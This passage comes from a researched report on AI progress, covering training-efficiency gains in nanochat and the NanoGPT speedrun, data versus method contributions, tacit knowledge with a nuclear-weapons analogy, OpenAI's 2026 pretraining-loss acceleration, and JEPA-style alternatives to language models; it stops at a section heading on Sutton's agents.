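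The 22-fold saving in operations came in two stages. Karpathy's 2024 model needed about a third as many operations as the original. Gundlach credits this to FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of educational web pages, and to having enough text that the model didn't have to train on the same pages repeatedly. By January 2026 the number of operations had fallen by another factor of about seven. Karpathy was still using FineWeb-Edu, so changes to the model and its training probably explain most of this second drop, though the two runs were judged by different tests.

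Better data helped again in March, when switching to Nvidia's ClimbMix text collection was the main reason training time fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. A contributor had suggested ClimbMix after Karpathy tried several other collections, each with worse results. Six days later, changes that AI agents had found while working on a 12-layer model cut the time for the 24-layer model to 1.80 hours.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

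Many of nanochat's methods came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that Keller Jordan set up in 2024. Contestants race to train a small language model on eight H100s to a loss of 3.28 or lower on FineWeb, a collection of web text. At a loss of 3.28, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 27 on geometric average. The target comes from Karpathy's rebuild of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. That rebuild took 90 minutes and cost $20 on older chips (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*), and took 45 minutes on H100s.

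Under the rules in Jordan's *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024), contestants may not change the training text. They also have to repeat their run often enough to show that luck is an unlikely explanation for the result. Everyone can read the code behind each record and start from it. These were some of the largest steps in the first six months:

| Date | Main change | Record before | Record after |
|---|---|---|---|
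| June 2024 | Rotary positions, better learning rate | 45 minutes | 31.4 minutes |
| 4 October 2024 | Muon optimizer | 31.4 | 24.9 |
| 14 October 2024 | Squared rectified units, normalised queries and keys, new starting weights | 22.3 | 15.2 |
| 6 November 2024 | Extra connections between layers, limits on output values | 10.8 | 8.2 |
| 19 November 2024 | FlexAttention, a library for computing attention | 7.2 | 5.03 |

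Muon, which Jordan introduced with Jeremy Bernstein, changes how training uses the slopes from backpropagation. The slopes for one layer form a matrix, and this matrix can be written as a sum of separate directions of change, each with its own strength. A few strong directions usually dominate the step. Muon makes all the strengths roughly equal, so that training also makes progress in the weak ones. It first divides the matrix by its overall size and then applies this formula to every strength s five times:

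s → 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

If two directions start with strengths of 10 and 0.1, the division turns these into 1 and 0.01. After five rounds of the formula, both are about 0.70. The formula needs only matrix multiplications, which graphics chips do quickly, and Jordan reports that it adds less than 2% to the training time.

Later records often refined earlier ones. One in December 2024 introduced value embeddings, extra learned numbers that feed into the attention values. Over the next three records, contestants rearranged these embeddings, split them and then removed some, along with making other changes, and the time fell from 4.41 to 3.57 minutes. In the summer and autumn of 2025, contestants combined many smaller changes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16, each estimated to save between half a second and four seconds.

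METR's *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (2026) examines all 77 records up to March 2026, by which point 36 contributors had cut the training time to 1.43 minutes. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, sorted the records by the source of their main idea. Ideas imported from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times, and ideas invented for the contest 1.6 times. On a logarithmic scale, imported and adapted ideas together account for more than four fifths of the speedup. The sorting involves judgement, and one researcher did it with an AI assistant. METR counts Muon as invented for the contest, but Jordan had already worked out several of its details in a similar contest for image recognition.

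The contest is strong evidence that improvements can build on one another. Every new record has to beat the best existing one, which avoids the weak baselines that misled search researchers. But contestants always start from a working transformer, so the contest can't show how much would carry over to a different kind of method.

The record also leaves out failed attempts, which make up most of the work. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes dozens of failed experiments behind a 0.6-second gain that brought the record to 81.2 seconds. On a related track that counts training steps, AI agents at Prime Intellect made about 10,000 runs to lower the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. METR (2026) estimates very roughly that each further 1% gain in the speedrun costs $2,500 of human labour. Even so, an AI research system cut the time to 77.3 seconds in June, according to Wang (2026).

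Some of the gains shrink in larger models. Jordan scaled up the October 2024 code to 1.5 billion weights and matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version at the same prices. That cut the cost by a factor of 2.5, while at the small size the same code was about 3.5 times as fast as Karpathy's. Jordan accepts that some of the contest's techniques probably won't work at larger scales. Karpathy concluded that "small-scale tuning doesn't transfer" after finding that several of them did not help nanochat.

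Gundlach finds that, unlike the transformer, no change in the speedrun clearly helps more at larger scale. He estimates that, with the data held fixed, methods at this size improved by a factor of about 1.6 per year from 2019 to 2026.

### Seven years of recipes and data

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 to separate the effects of data from those of methods. A recipe covers the model's design, the optimizer, the starting weights and the training settings. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The collections range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and more carefully filtered.

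Patel and Han then trained models on combinations of the two, such as the 2019 recipe with 2025 data, using up to 10^19 FLOP, about a quarter of the compute in nanochat's January run. They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. Comparing pretraining loss on one fixed text would have favored models trained on similar text.

At 10^19 FLOP, better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and better recipes gave a gain of 3.7. If the two gains are independent, they multiply to 44, and data accounts for about two thirds of the total on a logarithmic scale.

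The gains from new data and new recipes seem to be mostly independent. Patel and Han fitted a simple model in which each recipe and each text collection adds a fixed number of points to the score. If new data alone added six points and a new recipe alone added three, both together would add nine. This model explained 88% of the variation in scores. The other 12% could come from chance or from recipes that suit particular data. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, however, the gains from separate components of the transformer overlapped.

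Test scores are noisier than pretraining loss, so Patel and Han repeated runs with different random numbers to get clearer estimates. The choice of test may also favour newer data. UltraFineWeb's developers trained a filter to pick text that improves a model's performance, and Gundlach warns that educational text such as FineWeb-Edu may simply be closer to the content of tests like HellaSwag. He estimates that better text gave only a two- to fourfold gain over a similar period when the amount of text stays the same.

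However, the amount of text probably explains little of Patel and Han's result. With the balance of model size and text that Chinchilla's developers recommended, a model trained with 10^19 FLOP would need about 6 billion tokens of text. OpenWebText already had more than that in 2019.

The larger concern is that these gains probably depend on model size. Patel and Han think clean data matters most for small models, which have little room to store anything useless. Large models may do better with more text of lower average quality, because strict filtering leaves so little that training has to repeat it many times. Many model improvements, by contrast, matter more for large models, because they keep training stable, fit it into memory or spread it over more chips, which small experiments don't require. The 12.0 for data is therefore probably too high for the largest models, and the 3.7 for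 model improvements too low. The 3.7 also leaves out the switch from LSTMs, since the 2019 recipe already used a transformer.

If the field had to change its method, gains from better data would be more likely to remain useful than gains from better training recipes. A new design that learns from text could use UltraFineWeb immediately, whereas much of OLMo-2's recipe would help only if the design resembled a transformer. But data may not keep improving at the same pace. Patel and Han point out that there is only one internet to filter, and they did not test whether text written by models can add to it.

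### If the trained models disappeared

If every trained model vanished, developers would still have the papers, code, text, chips and people. They could rebuild a model like GPT-2 in a few hours, and a leading model by paying for its final training run again.

Some of what remained would be less useful than it looks, because developers now use models to make new models. They could keep the text earlier models had written, but they couldn't produce more until they had trained new ones. They would also need to retrain the filters that select good text, and their engineers would work more slowly without AI. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before they had AI, and a researcher at METR estimates that coding agents alone more than double each employee's output.

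The figures for GPT-2 suggest that the newer chips and the newer methods would each be valuable without the other, though having only one would be worse than having both. On 2019 chips at 2019 prices, nanochat's January recipe would cost about $460 if software used the same share of the chips' speed as it does on the H100. The 2019 recipe on 2026 chips would cost about $1,600. Both are less than 4% of what OpenAI's run cost. The $460 estimate is optimistic, because programmers would have to rewrite software made for the H100.

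Written records have gaps too, as Karpathy found with LeCun's digit reader, and nobody outside OpenAI can repeat GPT-2's training exactly. In both cases the missing details hardly mattered, because later methods worked better. Such gaps would matter more to someone rebuilding the newest and largest systems, for which no better methods exist yet.

### What blueprints leave out

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi studied how much know-how people can lose even when the documents survive. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice, such as how to ride a bicycle. Tacit knowledge can be lost if nobody passes it on.

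Physicists badly underestimated how much work an atomic bomb would require. The first plans for the Los Alamos laboratory called for 18 physicists and 20 assistants. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, according to the version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. Much of the extra work was practical, such as casting high explosives without cracks or bubbles.

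Copying the bomb was hard as well. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence "a sketch, measurements and a detailed description" of the American design. The Soviet team still had to redo the calculations and experiments. It took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the Americans took to build the original. Britain took five years, although more than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos and helped write a manual from memory. The British could not stop their explosive castings from shrinking unevenly, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

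MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. One said a new designer needs five years to become useful. Another had tried to put the necessary knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic."

This evidence has weaknesses. The Soviet and British teams also had to produce their own plutonium, and nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. Some designers may have stressed their own judgement because they opposed a ban on nuclear tests. But even with good documents, the copying took about as long as the original work, which is close to starting over in the sense used here, although the underlying physics did carry over.

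MacKenzie and Spinardi give three reasons not to exaggerate the point, and all apply to AI. People pursue something more confidently when they know it is possible, and a team rebuilding language models would know that large transformers work. Related industries have some of the same skills, as the nuclear power industry does for nuclear weapons. There may also be a simpler route to a cruder product, and nanochat already provides such a route.

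### The unpublished know-how of the leading laboratories

Nobody has measured how much of what the leading AI laboratories know is tacit, so any comparison with weapons design rests on inference. The strongest similarity is that full-scale trials are rare and expensive in both fields, and small ones can mislead. Karpathy tuned nanochat on a 12-layer model to process half a million tokens per step, then found that a 26-layer model did better with a million. Weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that they needed experience to know which parts of their simulations to trust. Engineers planning a very large training run probably need the same kind of judgement about small experiments.

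In other ways AI know-how should be easier to preserve. A training run logs its loss at every step and can restart from a saved copy, whereas a nuclear explosion destroys the instruments next to it. Copies of a program are also identical, unlike castings from the same mould, and Karpathy's repeated runs varied only slightly.

Outsiders also rediscover or publish much of what the laboratories keep to themselves. Muon, for example, came out of a public contest and was then used to train two very large models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Several teams at Microsoft know how to build a training pipeline because the company has several, by Langford's count, though the duplication looks wasteful. The industry would lose this knowledge only if many companies stopped at about the same time and their staff stayed away from the work for years. MacKenzie and Spinardi were thinking of a gap of about two generations.

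A long stall could still do some damage if investors withdrew and teams broke up. Skills that people can practise on eight rented chips would survive most easily. The skills most at risk are probably those needed to keep a training run stable across hundreds of thousands of chips, because only a few companies can afford to practise them.

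## The pretraining slowdown of 2024 and 2025 and the acceleration of 2026

No leading AI laboratory has yet stalled for long enough to break up its teams. The closest case was in 2024 and 2025, when larger pretrained models disappointed the companies that had paid for them. In early 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall again, about seven times faster than before.

### Disappointing models

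In November 2024, Bloomberg News reported diminishing returns at three leading AI companies. OpenAI had finished the first round of training on a model it called Orion. People familiar with the work said Orion did poorly on unfamiliar coding questions and improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5. Google's next version of Gemini was falling short of the company's expectations. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus did better than the previous Opus, but not by as much as it should have, given its size and cost.

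Part of the trouble was that companies were finding it harder to get new, high-quality human-written text, and Orion's training data included too little code. According to The Decoder, which cited The Information, OpenAI responded by setting up a "Foundations Team". OpenAI had already trained Orion partly on text from GPT-4 and o1, the company's first reasoning model, and one employee saw a risk that Orion would come to resemble them.

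Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that scaling laws were empirical regularities, "not laws of the universe", and that he would bet on them continuing. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face said that "different training approaches" might be needed.

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares it with GPT-4o, the company's standard model, and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

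| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| Freelance programming jobs (SWE-Lancer Diamond) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all of these tests, so making a model larger still improved it. But o3-mini, which cost far less to run, scored much higher in mathematics. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.5 was too expensive to replace GPT-4o and that it might not keep offering the model to developers. Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) reported that pretraining had begun to offer diminishing returns and that companies had turned to reasoning instead. The obstacle to scaling pretraining in early 2025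 was therefore mainly cost, because companies had found a cheaper way to improve their models.

Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could count on a known recipe. He thought the field was now back in an age of research, "just with big computers". Like LeCun and the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton, he thinks important ideas are missing, but the return to research he describes would still use the chips the field already has.

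### Reasoning models and what they reused

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers train it with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics and coding. In one common method, the model attempts each problem several times. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25. Each right attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. Training makes the word choices in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these differences.

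If all eight attempts fail, the differences are all zero and the model learns nothing, so developers start from a pretrained model. A pretrained model that solves a hard problem 1% of the time has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. A network with random weights, picking from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, would produce a particular five-token answer about once in 10^25 attempts.

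In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained weights of its V3 model, without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. The model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. What the model had learned in pretraining carried over, along with the software and the chips.

OpenAI's models followed the same pattern. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index like the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale. It attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

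Overall progress therefore sped up during the supposed stall. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several trends to four measures of ability. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fitted three of the measures best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. These three measures are weighted heavily towards mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. The data for that measure covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a change would have been hard to detect.

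How far could this go without better pretraining? Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, fitted a formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026:

ECI score = constant + a × pretraining loss + b × release date

The coefficient b, the yearly improvement among models with equal pretraining loss, was 6.9 points, while the best open-weight models were improving by 13.3 points a year. On this estimate, if pretraining loss stopped falling, progress would continue at about 52% of its usual speed, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%.

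That is probably a little optimistic as a forecast for a real stall, because developers of open models can train on the outputs of stronger closed models, which may have benefited from better pretraining. Ivanov also doubts whether the result applies to the leading closed models, particularly if reinforcement learning and longer reasoning were the only ways left to improve them.

### The loss curves

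Outsiders could only guess what had happened to pretraining until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI draw on an ability that pretraining has already created, so developers should track pretraining loss (log-perplexity) directly.

OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 and GPT-4's was about 0.91. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to geometric average probabilities of about 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token. The differences per token add up over the thousands of tokens in a program.

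Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR. They fitted two joined straight lines to the losses and release dates of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, the loss fell more in the nine months after February 2026 than in the three years before.

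Most of the improvement in those three years came at the beginning. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. The exception was the large and expensive GPT-4.5, which had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. OpenAI could evidently have lowered its loss sooner if it had been willing to run bigger models.

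Models can also become cheaper to run while their loss stays flat. Patel and Han note that the ratio of training text to model size in leading models is up to 100 times the Chinchilla recommendation. Training a smaller model on more text uses pretraining compute less efficiently, but the finished model is cheaper to run, both for customers and for the many attempts that reinforcement learning requires. Some of the improvement in pretraining between 2023 and 2025 probably went into making models cheaper to run.

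In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) concludes from OpenAI's figures that pretraining never stopped producing gains and had merely become less exciting than reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 supports that view. But for the models that most customers used, the measured gains had slowed sharply for nearly three years. That is a stall in the sense used here, though it affected only pretraining.

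The figure of seven is also partly due to the flat years. The loss fell by an average of roughly 0.06 a year between GPT-3.5 in late 2022 and the model with a loss of 0.76 about four years later. The rate since February 2026 is a little under three times that average.

Anthropic, whose chief science officer Jared Kaplan had led OpenAI's 2020 work on scaling, published its own curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), Kaplan also writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased models' abilities while barely changing their loss.

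Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's curve. Before 2026, Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies measured loss on different texts, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared, not their values.

### Is the break real?

Changes in measurement, such as a new tokenizer, might account for some of the pattern. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and a model has an average loss of 0.91 per token, or 910 in total. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 900 tokens and the model predicts the file equally well, the loss per token rises to 1.01. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. If it didn't,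 the loss would seem to have fallen less after GPT-4 than it did. But OpenAI made the switch in 2024, so the switch can't explain a fall that began in 2026.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries instead that newer models look better because developers now train them on more code and OpenAI measured the loss on code. Ivanov's data are evidence against this, at least for open models. Models that predicted code well also predicted web pages and other text well, and the choice of text made little difference to the results. But OpenAI says its sample was small, and nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement.

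Test scores did not start rising faster when the loss began falling faster, which is more puzzling. Techkoll reports that neither ECI nor METR's index shows a matching change in trend in early 2026. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how well they reason through a problem over a long series of tokens. Tests reward both. An index could therefore rise 15 points in one year almost entirely through better reasoning, and another 15 the next year with half of the gain coming from lower loss. The loss would then fall much faster in the second year, even though the index rose at the same rate.

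This fits what Lorica and Kaplan report about reinforcement learning, though METR offers it only as a possibility. If it is right, the fall in loss is real, but overall progress sped up less than a factor of seven suggests. METR puts the factor itself between four and ten, depending on how the trend is fitted.

A change of pace at one company can also look like a change across the field. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, examines ECI scores for each laboratory separately. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and whichever was ahead set the industry trend. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later, caused both accelerations. The argument is about test scores and came before OpenAI published its losses, but it is a good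 reason not to treat OpenAI's curve as a record of the whole field.

### Compute, AI assistance or a backlog

If the fall in loss is real, more compute is an obvious possible cause. OpenAI's chart gives dates but no amounts of compute, and Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against FLOP. Without that, the size of the advance is very hard to judge. Suppose OpenAI's loss followed the curve that Gundlach and colleagues measured for small transformers, in which ten times more compute cuts the reducible loss by 19%. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would then take about 7 times more compute if the irreducible loss were zero, and more than 130 times more if it were 0.5.

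On any such curve, each further tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by a smaller absolute amount, so steady growth in compute should produce a slowing decline in loss. Compute alone could explain the acceleration only if OpenAI increased its pretraining compute much faster in 2026 than in the preceding years. That is possible, given how little it seems to have scaled up before.

AI help with research is the explanation with the largest implications, because the better AI it produces could speed up research further. A plausible mechanism is that AI agents could try out different collections of training data and measure the results. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training data came from this kind of work. The timing fits less well. Final training runs at this scale take roughly three to four months by outside estimates, so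 a model that was ready in March 2026 used methods its developers had mostly settled on in 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of rough analyses of Anthropic's progress, treats Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, as one possible starting point for a speed-up from AI help. It also includes a guess that improvements in pretraining take three to six months longer to show up than those in later training.

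AI help could thus have contributed to the models of late 2026 but probably not much to the first drop. Even at Anthropic, where METR questioned staff, the causes are unclear. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration there. Two of the 11 researchers it quoted mentioned hiring, and one considered it the biggest factor.

Another LessWrong user, gw, offers the explanation that best fits the timing at OpenAI. *gw's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI solved its training problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated in the meantime, and then scaled up quickly on chips it already had. The five or six months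 between Spud and GPT-6.2 would leave enough time for one or more further large training runs.

A backlog like this should produce a sharper break at the company that had been stuck than at one that had kept going, and the two loss curves show this. The backlog would also explain why the loss was so flat beforehand, which AI help does not. gw presents it as the hypothesis to beat, not as an established fact, and Brockman is an executive describing his own product. If gw is right, the rapid fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Pachocki expects the opposite and thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining could arrive as soon as 2027. The losses of the next few models will help settle this, especially if OpenAI publishes how much compute it used to train them.

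### What builds up during a stall

gw's account describes a small overhang of unused chips and methods. How large an overhang becomes depends on who keeps working. Suppose that a company trains no larger models for two years. During that time chips become twice as cost-effective, and researchers elsewhere cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year. When the company starts again, the same budget goes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 times as far. On the curve for small transformers, that would cut the reducible loss by 24% in a single step. If all research had stopped as well, only the factor of 2 from chips would remain, and the cut would be 6%.

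| Input | Stall while funding continues | Stall after funding and staff leave |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Become cheaper, and companies own more of them | Keep improving for other uses, perhaps more slowly |
| Methods | Untried ideas pile up | Published ideas survive, but few people add to them |
| Data | Collections grow and filters improve | Existing collections survive |
| Software | Improves | Slowly stops working on new chips |
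| Trained models | Remain useful for new training methods | Survive as files |
| Practical skill | Grows | Fades as people move to other work |

OpenAI was in the middle column. Its mainline models' loss stopped falling, but the company was selling them, training reasoning models on top of them and hiring. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on AI capabilities grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year. Within months of the first reports of trouble, reinforcement learning gave investors a reason to keep paying, so we don't know how they would have reacted to two years without visible progress.

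The right-hand column also involves a risk that was smaller in earlier downturns. AI companies are now among the chip industry's largest customers, and if they stopped buying, manufacturers would have less money to develop faster AI chips. That is a reason to doubt Leicht's expectation that chips would keep getting cheaper during an AI plateau because so many industries use them. Existing chips would still work, and bankrupt owners might sell them cheaply, which could help small research groups for a few years.

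American machine translation after 1966 is a closer precedent for a stall in which research also loses its funding. When IBM's group revived the subject two decades later, it took its main ideas from speech recognition, where researchers had kept working.

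## The proposed replacements for large language models and what they would keep

If language models stalled for good, the field would depend on people who had kept working on other approaches, as several well-known researchers are doing now. Yann LeCun builds systems that learn from video, and Richard Sutton wants agents that learn from their own experience. François Chollet combines neural networks with a search for programs, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit rules. All four think language models alone won't lead to human-level intelligence. They disagree about why, so their alternatives would keep different parts of today's systems.

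Doubts like theirs are common. In a 2025 report, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, in which 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The question covered all current approaches, although people often cite the result as a verdict on language models. Someone who thought that a transformer needed just one more idea could also have answered "unlikely", and no question was about how much existing work a new approach would reuse. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sees a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* on the news site Transformer.

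### LeCun's comparison with a four-year-old

In April 2024 LeCun said that language models were useful but, on the path to human-level intelligence, "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end", as The Next Web (2024) reported. His best-known argument compares a model's training text with what a child sees by the age of four. Sina's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) gives the figures he used in a recent interview:

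- Text: 20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes
- Vision: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes per second = about 115 terabytes

Both come to roughly 100 terabytes. LeCun concludes that training on text alone can never produce human-level AI.

LeCun's earlier figures gave the child a much larger advantage. In *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, he put the text at 20 terabytes and the optic nerve at 20 megabytes per second, which gives the child more than 50 times as much data. He has since raised the figure for text and cut the one for the optic nerve to a tenth.

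The choice of unit matters more than the exact ratio. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so a byte of visual data probably carries much less information than a byte of text. Children born blind also reach human-level intelligence without any of those 115 terabytes. They can touch, hear and move, so this doesn't show that text would be enough, but it does show that the amount of visual data can't be decisive. Even if LeCun is right about text, his argument mainly supports using different training data, and a transformer can learn from video too.

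LeCun also points to things machines can't do. In a talk described by Columbia Engineering, he said that any 17-year-old can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, yet no car can drive itself everywhere. That was still true in July 2026, when he added household robots to his examples, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026). Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles, but they needed far more practice than a teenager. His claim in the earlier talk that language models cannot plan as many animals do has held up less well. By 2026 they could carry out many long, complicated tasks without supervision, although Transformer notes that they are often unreliable on tasks with many steps.

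### Predicting a summary of the scene

Predicting the next frame of a video pixel by pixel tends to produce a blur. If a pixel is equally likely to turn out black (0) or white (1), the guess with the lowest average squared error is 0.5, which is grey. LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of the missing part instead of its pixels. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a version on video as follows:

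1. Cut a clip into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, each two frames long, and hide some of them.
2. Run the visible blocks through a network called the encoder, which turns each into a list of numbers.
3. Give these lists and the positions of the hidden blocks to a second network, the predictor, which predicts a list for each hidden block.
4. Run the complete clip through a copy of the encoder to get the target lists. The copy's weights are a moving average of the encoder's recent weights.
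5. Add up the absolute differences between predictions and targets, and use backpropagation to reduce the total by adjusting the encoder and predictor.

If the prediction for a block is (0.5, 1.0) and the target is (0.7, 0.6), the error is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The lists don't have to record the position of every leaf, so the encoder can leave out details that nobody could predict. But the encoder could also give every block the same list, which would reduce the error to zero but make the predictions useless. The slowly changing copy in step 4 helps prevent this. *LeWorldModel* (2026) instead uses a second term in the training loss, in a model with only 15 million weights.

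V-JEPA 2 reuses much of earlier deep learning research. Its encoder and predictor are transformers with rotary position embeddings, and ImageNet supplied a quarter of its training samples. Its developers improved it much as others had improved language models. Training on more videos raised its average accuracy on six recognition tasks by 1.0 percentage point, using a larger network raised it by 1.5 points, and training for longer raised it by 0.8. They also connected it to a language model to answer questions about videos.

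They then kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video. Given a picture of the goal, the system compares the predicted results of different movements and chooses the ones that should bring it closest to that goal. It could pick up and place objects in two laboratories without any training data from either. *H-JEPA* (2026) stacks several such models, and the higher ones predict over longer periods. These systems have no reward model and no decoder to turn predictions back into pixels.

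Other companies' world models, which also try to predict how scenes change, stay closer to existing methods. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a transformer that generates images and video and improves with more training compute. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told the publication Transformer that today's general-purpose world models were "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". They need far more data, ideally first-person video of everyday tasks, so some start-ups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. Existing data may therefore carry over to world models less well than the other inputs.

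### A JEPA trained on text

Balestriero and LeCun (2026) make the most direct comparison with next-word prediction in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. They trained a network to give similar lists of numbers to different descriptions of the same picture, and checked how well it agreed with DINOv2, an image network trained separately. For each of 1,024 captions, they used the text network to find the ten most similar captions, and DINOv2 to find the ten pictures most similar to the one the caption described. They then counted how many of the ten captions belonged to one of the ten pictures.

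| Text network | Matches out of 10 |
|---|---|
| JEPA, 109 million weights | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5, a language model with 72 billion weights | 1.54 |
| Same design as the JEPA, trained on the same texts to predict the next token | 1.11 |

The JEPA approach needed 42 times fewer training samples to reach about the same agreement as next-token prediction. But the test measures only how similarly two networks arrange captions and pictures, not whether the small network can reason, write or do anything else a language model does. Balestriero and LeCun tuned the training settings only for their own method, which can make a competing method look weaker than it is, as it did in the research on recommender systems. One additional run with a different setting scored only 1.21.

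The network also depended on a language model for its data. A captioning program built on Meta's LLaMA-3 wrote two of the three descriptions of each picture. In a smaller experiment, replacing these with paraphrases generated without the picture reduced the score from 1.07 to 0.60. The rest of the system was familiar too, including the design of BERT, the AdamW optimizer and text from the web. Balestriero and LeCun also prove that next-token prediction has the form of a JEPA, though they consider it a poor one because it pairs the beginning of a text with its continuation instead of pairing two descriptions of one scene.

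### Sutton's agents that never stop learning

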